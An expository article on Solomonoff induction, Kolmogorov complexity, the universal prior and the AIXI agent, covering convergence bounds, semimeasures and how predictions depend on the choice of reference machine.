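# AIXI, Solomonoff induction and idealized universal agents

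## Background: programs, complexity and prediction

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting data. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data seen so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and uses their weighted outputs to predict what comes next. Ray Solomonoff outlined the idea in 1960 and published it at length in 1964. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, extends the method from prediction to action. It is an agent that uses Solomonoff's method to predict how the world will respond to each possible action, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run either exactly, however much time and memory it has. Researchers study them as ideals, to find out what good prediction and good decisions would look like without limits on computing power.

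### The prediction problem

A source emits bits one at a time. Before each bit, a predictor uses all the bits so far to assign a probability that the next one is a 1. After the bit arrives, the predictor receives a penalty, which is larger the lower the probability it gave to that bit. A common penalty is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability. A predictor that always assigns a probability of one half then receives a penalty of exactly 1 in every round.

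Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, a philosophical study of Solomonoff's proposal, builds on this game but acknowledges that it leaves out parts of science, such as deciding which data to gather. However, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, show how to recast other learning tasks in the same form. For instance, an image can be classified by listing each known image followed by its label, adding the new image at the end, and predicting how the sequence continues.

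Prediction is difficult because past data fit many continuations. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of the sequence 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9. Most people will recognize π, but the fraction 355/113 starts with the same six digits and first differs from π at the eighth digit.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this by counting the functions that send each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number from 0 to 18. A learner observes that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and wants to predict f(0). Sixteen inputs remain unobserved, with 19 possible outputs each, so 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the observations. Each of the 19 possible values of f(0) occurs in exactly 19^15 of them. A learner who starts out believing every function equally likely therefore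 gives each value of f(0) a probability of 1/19 both before and after the observations. It has learned nothing about any input it has not seen. Results of this kind are called "no free lunch" theorems.

The obvious guess is f(x) = x, but f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), with arithmetic modulo 19, fits just as well and gives f(0) = 9. Although the second formula looks contrived, counting the formulas in each family gives no reason to prefer the line. A statistician might say that the second formula comes from a larger and more flexible family, but it also belongs to a family of only 361 formulas (those that begin x³ − 4x² and leave the last two coefficients free), and there are also exactly 361 straight lines modulo 19.

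Rathmanner and Hutter call the assumption behind such theorems absurd, because nobody who has seen only black ravens thinks every colour is equally likely for the next one. They are right, but their objection leaves open which assumption to adopt instead, and experience cannot settle the question. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same counting argument to a learner that has met many prediction problems and seen the full solution to each. Every function is still equally represented among the possible solutions to the next problem. Evolution does not solve the problem either. In their toy model, each creature computes a fixed function and survives a day only if it gives the right output for that day's input. If the first generation is a uniform sample of all functions, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. This is a version of David Hume's problem of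 induction, and it means that a learner has to begin with some preference that its data did not supply.

Solomonoff induction favors whatever a short program can produce. Making this precise requires a definition of a program and a way to measure its length.

### Universal machines and self-delimiting programs

A Turing machine, the model of computation Alan Turing introduced in 1936, consists of a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. The tape is as long as the computation requires. Each rule specifies, for a given internal state and the symbol being read, which symbol to write, which way to move one square, and which state to enter next. The machine stops when it enters a special halting state, which may never happen.

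A *universal* Turing machine takes a coded description of any other machine, along with that machine's input, and reproduces what the other machine would do. Everyday computers work this way, and we call the coded description a program. The theory fixes one universal machine, the reference machine U, and measures all programs in U's language.

Turing also proved that some well-posed questions have no mechanical answer. The most famous is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Suppose a program H could do this for every program and input. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs yes, and stops if H outputs no. Given its own text, D would stop exactly if it does not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot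 exist. Nearly every impossibility result about Solomonoff induction and AIXI derives from this one.

According to the Church–Turing thesis, which logicians generally accept, a Turing machine can calculate anything that a person or a device could calculate by following fixed rules. The claim that all natural processes are computable goes further and is less secure. Rathmanner and Hutter accept it because every model that scientists use consists of precise rules, with random bits where physics requires them. Sterkenburg does not accept it, because he thinks the thesis concerns what we can calculate and gives little reason to believe that the world is limited in the same way.

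Programs are strings of bits, and a seemingly natural way to weight them is to halve the weight for each extra bit, so that a program of length ℓ has weight 2^(−ℓ). The total weight is then infinite, because the 2^ℓ strings of each length ℓ have a combined weight of 1. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, recount that Solomonoff encountered this problem in his 1960 report and fixed it with an ad hoc factor that shrinks with length.

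The clean solution is to admit only self-delimiting programs, which show by their own bits where they end, so that no program is the beginning of another. The set 0, 10, 110, 111 qualifies, and its weights are 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. The weights of any such set add up to at most 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality. Gács (2021) proves it in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* by treating programs as intervals. An endless string of bits can be read as a number between 0 and 1 written in binary, and the strings that begin with a program p of length ℓ fill an interval of length 2^(−ℓ), which is the program's weight. Two of these intervals cannot overlap, because a string in both would begin with both programs, and one program would then be the beginning of the other. Since the intervals all lie between 0 and 1, their total length is at most 1. A program's weight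 is also the chance of typing out exactly that program by flipping a coin for each bit.

Sequences with no natural end require a slightly different machine, called a monotone machine. It prints its output bit by bit as it reads its input, never erases what it has printed, and need not halt. Its programs do not have to be self-delimiting.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print x and stop.

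A one-line program can print a million alternating bits, 010101 and so on, by printing "01" half a million times. A program can always print a million coin flips by containing the whole string, which takes a million bits plus a few dozen to mark the length and a constant for the print instruction. For almost every such string, no program is much shorter. Programs are themselves strings of bits, and there are fewer than 2^(n−20) strings shorter than n − 20 bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one in a million strings of length n have a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Some strings look irregular but still have a short program. Most people would mistake a million binary digits of π for coin flips, yet a short program prints them.

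K depends on the reference machine, because a string that is easy to describe in one language may be awkward in another. The invariance theorem limits the damage. Let U and V be two universal machines. Someone can write an interpreter for V in the language of U, that is, a program that reads any V-program and carries it out. Put this interpreter in front of the shortest V-program for x, and the result is a U-program for x. Therefore

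K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where c is the length of the interpreter and does not depend on x. The same holds with the machines exchanged. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, notes that many regard this theorem as the birth of the field.

The theorem is more useful for large data sets than for small ones. For a file of a billion bits, an interpreter of ten thousand bits hardly matters. In the example with 19 points, the full table of any function takes about 81 bits, far less than most interpreters, so the theorem alone cannot show that f(x) = x is simpler than its contrived rival. Some reference machines would rank the rival as simpler. Researchers debate in a separate literature whether "natural" machines avoid such results.

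### Weighing hypotheses

Bayes' rule turns weights into predictions. Suppose a predictor has a list of hypotheses ν₁, ν₂, …, each of which assigns a probability to every finite string. Before any data arrive, hypothesis νᵢ has a prior weight wᵢ, and the weights sum to one. After the string x, its weight becomes

wᵢ · νᵢ(x) / Σⱼ wⱼ · νⱼ(x).

Observing x shifts weight from hypotheses that gave it a low probability to those that gave it a high one. The predictor then predicts the next bit by averaging the forecasts of all the hypotheses, using their current weights. Hutter and others write ξ for the resulting Bayesian mixture.

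An example with two hypotheses shows how quickly the mixture learns. Suppose "the bits alternate, starting with 0" has a prior weight of 1 percent and "the bits are fair coin flips" has 99 percent. If the first ten bits alternate, starting with 0, the alternating hypothesis gave them probability 1 and the coin hypothesis gave them 1/1024. The alternating hypothesis's weight therefore rises to about 91 percent, and the mixture gives the next alternation a probability of about 96 percent. After ten more alternating bits, the coin hypothesis's weight falls to roughly one in ten thousand. However, a hypothesis with a prior weight of zero stays at zero whatever the data.

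For Sterkenburg, a merit of this approach is that it shows exactly where the assumptions are made, in the choice of hypotheses and their prior weights. The weights cannot be neutral if the list of hypotheses is infinite, because equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Solomonoff's universal prior amounts to such a mixture of all computable hypotheses, weighted according to the length of their programs.

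No program can compute such a mixture, but uncomputable quantities differ in how well they can be approximated, and the later results depend on these differences. A quantity is *computable* if some program can calculate it to any requested accuracy. It is *approximable from below* (lower semicomputable) if some program can print a rising series of lower bounds that approach it, though the program need not show how far each bound is from the true value. One example is the probability that the reference machine halts when coin flips supply its program. This can be approximated by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's weight to a total when it halts. The total approaches the right value, but nobody can tell whether some long-running program is about to add a large amount.

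A quantity is *limit-computable* if a program can print a series of guesses that settle on the right value, where the guesses may move up as well as down. The ratio of two quantities that can be approximated from below is generally limit-computable, and Solomonoff's predictions are such ratios. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, single out this level of computability because an ordinary Turing machine cannot approximate anything beyond it.

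### Agents, rewards and values

Unlike a predictor, an agent affects what happens next. The theory describes agents with the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. At each time step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action for every history, or a probability for each action. An environment gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. The true environment, μ, is the one the agent faces.

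Designers express a goal through the rewards. A chess program, for example, might receive 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The value V of a policy in an environment is then the reward that one should expect from it over the whole future. Since an endless sum of rewards can be infinite, the theory multiplies the reward at step k by a discount factor γ_k, chosen so that the factors have a finite sum. As Catt defines it, the value at step t is

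V = (1/Γ_t) · E[ γ_t·r_t + γ_{t+1}·r_{t+1} + … ],

where E stands for the expectation given the history so far, r_k is the reward at step k, and Γ_t is the sum of the discount factors from step t onwards. Dividing by Γ_t keeps the value between 0 and 1.

Discounting also determines how far ahead an agent has reason to look. The effective horizon is the number of steps after which the remaining discount factors make up only a negligible share of the total. Under geometric discounting, where γ_k is the k-th power of a fixed number, the horizon stays the same as the agent ages. If that number is 0.99 and a negligible share means 1 percent, the horizon is 459 steps. Other discount schemes let the horizon grow or shrink over time, which affects how long an agent should explore.

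Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, explains how this setting differs from the usual one. Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, that the number of states is finite, and that the agent can recover from any mistake. The last assumption holds for an Atari game, which can be restarted after a loss, but not for a robot that can drive off a cliff. The general theory drops all three assumptions, so an agent may need to remember its entire history, and one bad action may do damage that it can never undo.

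If the agent knows its environment, it can calculate the best policy, however long that takes. The hard case is an unknown environment, where AIXI uses a Bayesian mixture over computable environments in place of the true one.

### How the theory came about

Gács and Vitányi trace the beginnings to the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy, one of the organizers, suggested that every mathematical problem could be stated as finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff offered as an exception the problem of predicting how a sequence continues from its initial segment. McCarthy wondered whether a machine that printed the segment and kept running would 
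produce a reasonable continuation, and the conversation ended there.

In a report of November 1960, Solomonoff combined this idea with Bayes' rule and a preference for short descriptions. His two-part paper of 1964 included a proof of the invariance theorem. He was looking for a prior, and complexity was a by-product. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov independently arrived at the same notion of complexity through questions about information and randomness, and published it in 1965. Few people seem to have noticed Solomonoff's papers until Kolmogorov began to credit him in 1968. Gregory Chaitin was the third to arrive at the definition, also in the 1960s.

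Solomonoff's early formulas were awkward and partly tentative. Leonid Levin, who heard of them from Kolmogorov, gave the universal prior its rigorous form in 1970–71. Solomonoff welcomed the new version but disliked that its probabilities can add up to less than one, and he argued for years in favour of rescaling them. Self-delimiting programs came slightly later, in papers by Levin and Gács in 1974 and Chaitin in 1975, according to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010).

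For several decades this remained a theory of prediction. Hutter added actions and rewards in 2000 and developed the result in a dense book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which citations date to either 2004 or 2005. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) describe their gentler 500-page textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, as both a prequel and a sequel. It teaches the prerequisites for the older book and covers research from the twenty years since.

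## Solomonoff's universal prior and what it guarantees

The universal prior, M, assigns to every finite string x a probability that the data will begin with x. It has two standard definitions, one based on feeding random bits to a computer and the other on averaging over a list of hypotheses.

### Two definitions of M

Let the reference machine U be a universal monotone machine, which prints its output bit by bit as it reads its program. Instead of writing a program, someone flips a fair coin for every bit that U reads. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. To calculate it, one would collect every program that makes U print x, possibly followed by more, and leave out any program that merely adds bits to one already in the collection. A program p of length ℓ(p) comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), so

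M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the collection. If a 100-bit program prints a million zeros, M gives that string a probability of at least 2^(−100). Most strings of a million coin flips have no such short program, and M gives each of them roughly 2^(−1,000,000).

Some programs print x and then nothing more, because they halt or loop forever. They count towards M(x), but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), the probabilities of x followed by a 0 and by a 1. M(x) is therefore strictly greater than M(x0) + M(x1) for every x, as Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) note in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*. This makes M a semimeasure, a function that gives the empty string at most 1 and every string at least as much as its two continuations together. A measure, the ordinary kind of probability distribution, satisfies both conditions with equality.

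Nobody can repair M by removing the programs that get stuck, because finding them would mean solving the halting problem. Solomonoff instead rescaled the two predictions so that they add up to 1:

M_norm(b | x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

Most researchers use the unnormalized version, M(b | x) = M(xb) / M(x), for technical convenience. Some interpret the lost probability as the chance that an agent dies (discussed in a later section).

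The other definition is a Bayesian mixture. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, write it as

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x),

where the sum runs over every semimeasure ν that some program can approximate from below, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest such program.

The universal prior mixes semimeasures, although mixing only the computable measures would seem more natural. As Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction*, a mixture of all computable measures is not itself computable, so it falls outside its own class. Semimeasures that can be approximated from below avoid this problem. Every monotone machine turns coin flips into samples from such a semimeasure, even if the machine sometimes gets stuck, and every such semimeasure comes from some machine. Since a program can list all the machines, it can also approximate the weighted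 sum of their semimeasures from below, so the mixture belongs to its own class. Sterkenburg regards semimeasures as mainly a formal device for achieving this, and he doubts attempts to give them a real-world meaning.

The two definitions yield the same class of priors. Every universal machine's coin-flip prior is exactly a mixture with computable weights, and every mixture with computable weights is the coin-flip prior of some universal machine. Sterkenburg traces the theorem partly to Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*. Before that, it was common knowledge only that the priors agree up to a constant factor. A coin-flip prior is a mixture because the first bits of the input determine which machine U imitates. Random flips therefore select a semimeasure by lot, and the remaining flips draw data from it. The weight of a semimeasure is the chance of flipping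 its code. (The weights 2^(−K(ν)) are not computable, but the mixture that uses them still agrees with M up to a constant factor.)

### A mixture of three hypotheses

To see how the predictions arise, suppose "fair coin" has weight 1/4, "all ones" 1/8, and "five ones, then zeros forever" 1/256, as if their shortest programs were 2, 3 and 8 bits long. The table shows each weight multiplied by the probability of the data under that hypothesis.

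| Hypothesis | No data yet | After 11111 | After 111110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 64/256 | 2/256 | 1/256 |
| All ones | 32/256 | 32/256 | 0 |
| Five ones, then zeros | 1/256 | 1/256 | 1/256 |
| Total | 97/256 | 35/256 | 2/256 |

At the start, half of the coin's 64 parts count toward a 1, as do all the parts of the other hypotheses. The probability that the first bit is a 1 is therefore (32 + 32 + 1)/97 = 65/97, or 67 percent. After five ones, the coin has 2 parts left, and the probability of another 1 is (1 + 32)/35 = 33/35, or 94 percent. "Five ones, then zeros" fits the data as well as "all ones", and it has little influence on the prediction only because its prior weight was 32 times smaller.

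If the sixth bit is a 0, "all ones" drops out. The coin and "five ones, then zeros" now have equal weight, so the probability of another 0 is 3/4.

All three hypotheses are measures, so the probabilities they assign to the next bit sum to 1. This changes if we add a program of weight 1/16 that prints two ones and stops. The total probability of 11 is then 65/256, of which the new program contributes 16/256. Since the program prints no third bit, its share counts toward neither continuation. The prediction before rescaling is 41/65 for a 1 and 8/65 for a 0, with the remaining 16/65 unassigned. Rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 1 raises the probability of a 1 to 41/49.

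### Dominance and log loss

The guarantees for M all start from a simple property of mixtures. A mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as each term:

ξ(x) ≥ w_ν · ν(x) for every string x,

where w_ν is the weight of ν. This is dominance. For M, the weight is 2^(−K(ν)), up to a constant factor that depends on the reference machine.

A prior can have this property without being a coin-flip prior. For example, a prior could give each value of the first bit a probability of exactly 1/2 and use M for the remaining bits. This prior still dominates every semimeasure that M dominates, but it loses no probability at the first bit, where M always loses some.

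Log loss is the penalty from the prediction game described earlier, minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the bit that arrives. Adding the penalties over many rounds corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, and their product is the probability of the whole string. The total log loss on x is therefore −log₂ ξ(x), and dominance becomes

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + log₂(1/w_ν).

The mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis ν by at most −log₂ w(ν), where w(ν) is the weight the mixture gives ν. For M, this bound is K(ν) bits plus a constant.

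In the example with three hypotheses, the mixture's loss on five ones is −log₂(35/256) = 2.87 bits. "All ones" has no loss on this string and a weight of 1/8, so the mixture's loss can be at most 3 bits. About 1.40 of the 2.87 bits arise before the first prediction, because the weights add up to only 97/256. The other 1.47 come from the five predictions. If the ones continue, the total approaches 3 bits but never reaches it. If the sixth symbol is a 0, the total is 7 bits, which is within the 8-bit limit given by the weight of "five ones, then zeros".

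The allowance does not grow with the data. A hypothesis with a 10,000-bit program can be at most 10,000 bits better than M in total, which over a billion rounds averages a hundred-thousandth of a bit per round.

The inequality holds for every string, whatever produced it. Sterkenburg relates this to an argument by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can show that induction will succeed but tried to show that it succeeds if any method does. Log loss makes that idea precise. If any computable predictor has a low total loss on a sequence, M does too, even if the source of the sequence is not computable. But a small difference in total loss does not ensure that the two predictors' probabilities converge on every sequence. M is also not computable, so it is not one of the predictors it is compared with.

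The proof does not require simple hypotheses to have more weight than complex ones. Sterkenburg infers that M's reliability comes from dominance, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds. He is right that any positive weights keep the excess loss finite, but the weights determine how large it can get. Since they add up to at most 1, only a few hypotheses can have large weights, and therefore low bounds on excess loss. M gives the large weights to hypotheses with short programs.

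### Data from a computable source

Log loss compares one predictor with another. To show that M's probabilities approach the true ones, one has to assume that true probabilities exist and that M covers them. Suppose, then, that the data are a random draw from a computable measure μ. By dominance, the expected excess of M's log loss over μ's, in natural logarithms, satisfies

E[ ln(μ(x) / M(x)) ] ≤ ln(1/w_μ),

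where ln(1/w_μ) is K(μ) · ln 2 plus a constant. The left side splits into one term per round, the relative entropy, which is the expected extra loss from predicting with M when μ is correct. For a binary outcome, relative entropy is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities, a fact known as Pinsker's inequality. Halving both sides gives

Σ E[ (M(1 | past) − μ(1 | past))² ] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ) + constant,

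where the sum runs over all rounds. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, credit this bound to Solomonoff.

An infinite sum of squares can be finite only if the squares shrink to zero, so M's predictions converge to μ's with probability 1. The bound also limits the number of bad predictions. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the sum is at most 347, ignoring the constant. Each prediction that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such predictions over an infinite future is at most about 34,700.

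Hutter and Muchnik show that the total error is unlikely to be much larger than the bound on its expected value. They measure error by the Hellinger distance, which adds up the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. The expected total of these distances is at most ln(1/w_μ), or 693 for a μ of 1,000 bits. The probability that the total exceeds this bound by c or more is at most e^(−c/2), so the probability of a total of 713 or more is below 1 in 20,000.

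M can greatly overestimate the probability of rare events. Hutter and Muchnik give the example of a source that emits a 1 at step n with probability 1/(2n³), so it has about a 45 percent chance of emitting only zeros. After a run of zeros, M's probability of a 1 at step n is proportional to 2^(−K(n)), which shrinks no faster than 1/n². The difference between M's prediction and the true probability still goes to zero, as the theorem requires, but M overestimates the chance of a 1 by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n. The ratio of M's prediction to the true probability does converge to 1 for the bits that actually occur.

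If the data form a computable sequence, such as the binary digits of π, then μ gives them probability 1 and has no loss. M's total log loss is then at most K bits plus a constant, where K is the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence. Suppose a forecaster always guesses the bit to which M gives the higher probability. A wrong guess means the actual bit had a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least 1 bit of loss. The forecaster therefore makes at most K wrong guesses, plus a constant, over the infinite sequence. In the example with three hypotheses, the weight of "five ones, then zeros" gives a limit of 8 wrong guesses. A forecaster using the mixture makes one, at the sixth bit, with a loss of 4.13 bits.

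Most real decisions carry other penalties. Leaving an umbrella at home on a wet day costs more than carrying it on a dry one. Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives a bound for any loss function with values between 0 and 1. Let L_μ be the expected total loss of someone who knows μ and always makes the choice with the lowest expected loss, and let L_M be the expected total loss of someone who chooses in the same way but uses M. Then

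L_M ≤ L_μ + 2√(L_μ · D) + 2D, where D = ln(1/w_μ).

The bound contains a square root because the theory limits only the squares of the errors. If the error is 1/√n in each of n rounds, the squares add up to 1 but the errors add up to √n. For a μ of 1,000 bits, D is about 693. If the informed chooser loses 100,000, the M-based chooser loses at most about 18,000 more. If the informed chooser loses 10 million, the difference is at most about 168,000, which is less than 2 percent. If the informed chooser loses nothing, the M-based chooser loses at most 1,386.

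This bound assumes that choices do not affect the data, just as carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather. Unlike the bound for log loss, it also needs a true μ. Aram (2022) raised the matter on a mailing list in *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction*, and Hutter replied that Bayesian mixtures still work for log loss with no assumption about the data. Other losses require a different way of combining predictors, studied as "prediction with expert advice".

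### Late errors

All of these bounds limit the total error, but none gives a time after which errors stop. For example, a short program can print a billion ones followed by endless zeros, so M makes few errors on this sequence. But one of them comes after a billion steps, when M assigns a probability very close to 1 to another 1. If the program that generates the data contains more such changes, more errors may follow. A forecaster cannot work out how many errors remain, because the bound depends on K(μ) and μ is unknown.

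### Exceptional random sequences

Convergence with probability 1 allows exceptions, as long as their combined probability is zero. Hutter and Muchnik report that a well-known textbook gave an incorrect proof that the exceptions are all non-random sequences, such as a fair coin landing heads forever. Random here means Martin-Löf random, the standard definition for a single infinite sequence. A sequence is random for μ if M never gives its initial segments more than some fixed multiple of the probability that μ gives them. Such a sequence passes every effective statistical test. The textbook's claim that M converges on all random sequences is a natural one, because randomness can be defined in terms of M.

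Hutter and Muchnik construct a counterexample for the fair coin. They define a random sequence, α, and a semimeasure, ρ, that is approximable from below. For any universal mixture M, they prove that either M or the average of M and ρ keeps deviating from the correct probability of 1/2 along α, by more than a fixed amount and in a non-vanishing fraction of rounds. The average is also universal, because it is always at least half of M, so at least one universal mixture fails on α. According to Saarinen's *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (2025), Lattimore and Hutter later found that every universal mixture fails on some random sequence. Saarinen extends Hutter and Muchnik's argument, and one of Lattimore and Hutter's, from the fair coin to any computable measure that satisfies a certain boundedness condition.

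These failures matter little in practice, because a fair coin produces α with probability zero, but they raise the question of whether M is the best prior. Hutter and Muchnik prove that a mixture of only computable measures converges on every random sequence, although their bound on its total error is doubly exponential in the complexity of μ. Sterkenburg asks why anyone who has already given up on computable predictions should not prefer such a mixture, which also loses no probability.

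Ease of approximation, one possible answer, may give M only a small advantage. The forum post *an anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, which has not been peer reviewed, presents a limit-computable mixture of all computable measures. The method treats each program's outputs as constraints on a measure and adds them in stages. If the constraints ever conflict, it stops adding them and fills in the rest of the measure by a fixed rule. A program that computes a measure keeps that measure, and any other program still yields a computable one. M's predictions are also only limit-computable, so if the proof is correct, the mixture is no harder to predict with than M.

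### Sequences with only some predictable bits

In many tasks, only part of the data is predictable. Lattimore and colleagues discuss sequences such as 00 11 00 00 11, in which each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits can be anything. The copying rule is easy to learn, but if no computable measure describes the odd-numbered bits, none describes the whole sequence, and the convergence theorem does not apply. Similarly, in image classification, a simple rule may connect each image to its label even if no computable process determines which images turn up.

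Lattimore and colleagues prove that the rescaled predictor, M_norm, learns such patterns. If a computable rule correctly predicts infinitely many of the bits and abstains on the rest, the probability that M_norm assigns to the correct value of each predicted bit converges to 1. Plain M can fail to converge, even in the copying example.

Lost probability causes the failure. For any number n, a program can build a string one bit at a time while computing better and better lower bounds on M. Whenever it finds that one of the two possible continuations has a probability above 2^(−n), it appends the other bit. Each step discards more than 2^(−n) of probability, so the string must stop growing, and both continuations then have a probability of at most 2^(−n). Yet the string itself has a probability of about 2^(−K(n)) or more, because a program that contains n can print it by following these steps.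 For large n, that is far greater than 2^(−n). Almost all of the string's probability therefore belongs to programs that print it and then never print another bit.

Lattimore and colleagues join such strings together and double each bit to obtain a copying sequence on which M's probability for the correct copy repeatedly falls short of 1. The harm is limited, because this probability never falls below some positive constant, and one can still predict by choosing the likelier bit. They were still surprised that rescaling mattered, since earlier results about prediction with M had not depended on it.

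They did not establish how fast M_norm learns, and their proof used an unpublished result that Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find in any public version. Bauwens and Kuznetsov have now supplied rates. If a program of k bits decides which sequences fit the pattern, the sum of squared errors on the predictable bits is finite, but its upper bound grows exponentially with k. For data from a computable source, the corresponding bound grows only in proportion to the program's length. The sum of the unsquared errors can grow without limit. Even if every label is 0, for some inputs the errors on N labels add up to at least the order of log N / (log log N)².

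The results are better for classifiers that run within a fixed computable time limit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films. The classifier is simple, but a realistic probability distribution over films would be enormously complex, which makes Solomonoff's original bound useless here. They show that the total squared error is at most about k³, apart from logarithmic factors, where k is now the length of the classifier's program, regardless of how complex the films are.

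Online algorithmic probability is a variant of M that takes the inputs as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels. With this variant, even the unsquared errors have a finite total. Hutter uses the same construction for agents, with actions in place of inputs and the environment's responses in place of labels.

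## How predictions depend on the reference machine

The guarantees for M hold on every universal machine, but each contains a constant that depends on the machine, and the theory does not limit how large that constant can be. Therefore, for any finite amount of data and any prediction, one can choose a machine whose prior makes that prediction.

### A machine made to order

For any reference machine U and long string s, say a million coin flips, we can build a machine V that reads its program until it finds a 1 or has read ten zeros. If it finds a 1, it prints s. If it reads ten zeros, it runs the rest of the program as U would. V is universal because it can run any U-program with ten zeros in front. But the one-bit program "1" makes V print s, while the shortest program that prints s on U is almost certainly about a million bits long.

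When coin flips supply the program, V fails to print s only if the first ten flips are all 0. Its prior therefore gives every bit of s, including the first, a probability of at least 1023/1024. The invariance theorem still holds, but V needs only ten bits to imitate U, while U needs about a million to imitate V because its interpreter has to contain s.

V need not print a fixed string. It could use the remaining flips to draw data from any computable distribution q. If it switches to U only after k zeros, its prior is

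M_V(x) = (1 − 2^(−k)) · q(x) + 2^(−k) · M_U(x).

This prior follows q until q's total log loss exceeds that of M_U by about k bits. Suppose k is 1,000, the data are all zeros, and q gives every 0 a probability of 1/4. Then q loses 2 bits per round, and M_V needs a little over 500 zeros before it expects another. With a k of one million, it needs about half a million. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a suitable machine can distribute the prior's probability over the strings of any fixed length in any way one likes. (For agents, the same freedom produces dogmatic priors, discussed in a later section.)

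A perverse machine can also be simple. Suppose a machine W runs every program as U does, but flips each output bit after the thousandth. After a thousand zeros, W's prior gives a 1 the same high probability that U's prior gives another 0. On W, a program for endless zeros has to change its behavior after the thousandth bit to cancel the flip, so "zeros forever" is the contrived hypothesis. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem with the word "grue", which applies to things that are green up to some date and blue afterwards. Someone who grew up with "grue" instead of "green" would need to mention a date to define "green".

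### What more data settle

If two reference machines are fixed in advance, the difference between their complexities per bit shrinks to zero as the data grow. If the data also come from a computable source, the predictions from both priors converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, and so to each other.

*Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) illustrates how close two universal priors are by contrasting them with two coins, one fair and one that lands heads 51 percent of the time. The second coin is about 400 million times as likely as the first to land heads a thousand times in a row, and this ratio grows without limit as the run gets longer. For two universal priors, the ratio of the probabilities they assign to a string stays between fixed bounds for all strings.

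In their paper, they debate a theory of Müller's in which the universal prior governs what an observer will experience next. The theory predicts only what holds for every universal machine. Each machine has to stay fixed as the data grow because, as Sterkenburg points out, if someone picks the sequence first and two machines afterwards, the ratio between the probabilities they assign it can be anything. Even for two fixed machines, there are sequences on which the predictions never converge.

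McQueen and Müller do not define how long a string has to be before the choice of reference machine stops mattering. They compare this to perturbation theory in physics, where a parameter has to be "small" but no exact threshold exists. The lack of a threshold may be acceptable in a theory about very long strings, but it does not help a forecaster who has a thousand observations and no reason to prefer machine U to machine V.

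### Attempts to single out a machine

One suggestion is to accept only machines that have short interpreters for one another. Common programming languages pass this test, and a machine with a million random bits built in fails it when compared with them. However, the test only compares machines with each other. If the output of every machine in a passing group is changed in the same way, for instance by flipping every bit after the thousandth, the same interpreters still work within the group, so the altered group passes too. The change can be arbitrarily complex, so the interpreters needed between the original and altered groups can be arbitrarily long. Preferring the original group requires naming a standard machine, which the test was meant to avoid.

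In 2010, Müller tried to derive weights for universal machines from the whole set of them. He considered a random walk among the machines, in which a step from one machine to another is more probable the shorter the code the first needs to imitate the second. Unnatural machines should be hard to imitate, so the walk should rarely visit them. If the walk had a stationary distribution, meaning one that the walk leaves unchanged, it would supply weights that did not depend on where the walk began.

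Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists, because of the same symmetry that makes the test of short interpreters fail. Relabelling the outputs of all machines in the same way does not change the probability of any step in the walk. The walk can get from any universal machine to any other, so there can be at most one stationary distribution, and relabelling would leave it unchanged. It would then give a machine and all its relabelled versions equal weight. But each machine has infinitely many relabelled versions, and infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to 1.

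Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, instead averages the machines' priors using a hyperprior, which gives every universal machine a positive weight. He proves that these averages are exactly the priors that single universal machines produce. One direction is straightforward, because a single machine can reproduce the average by using the first bits of its program to select which machine to imitate.

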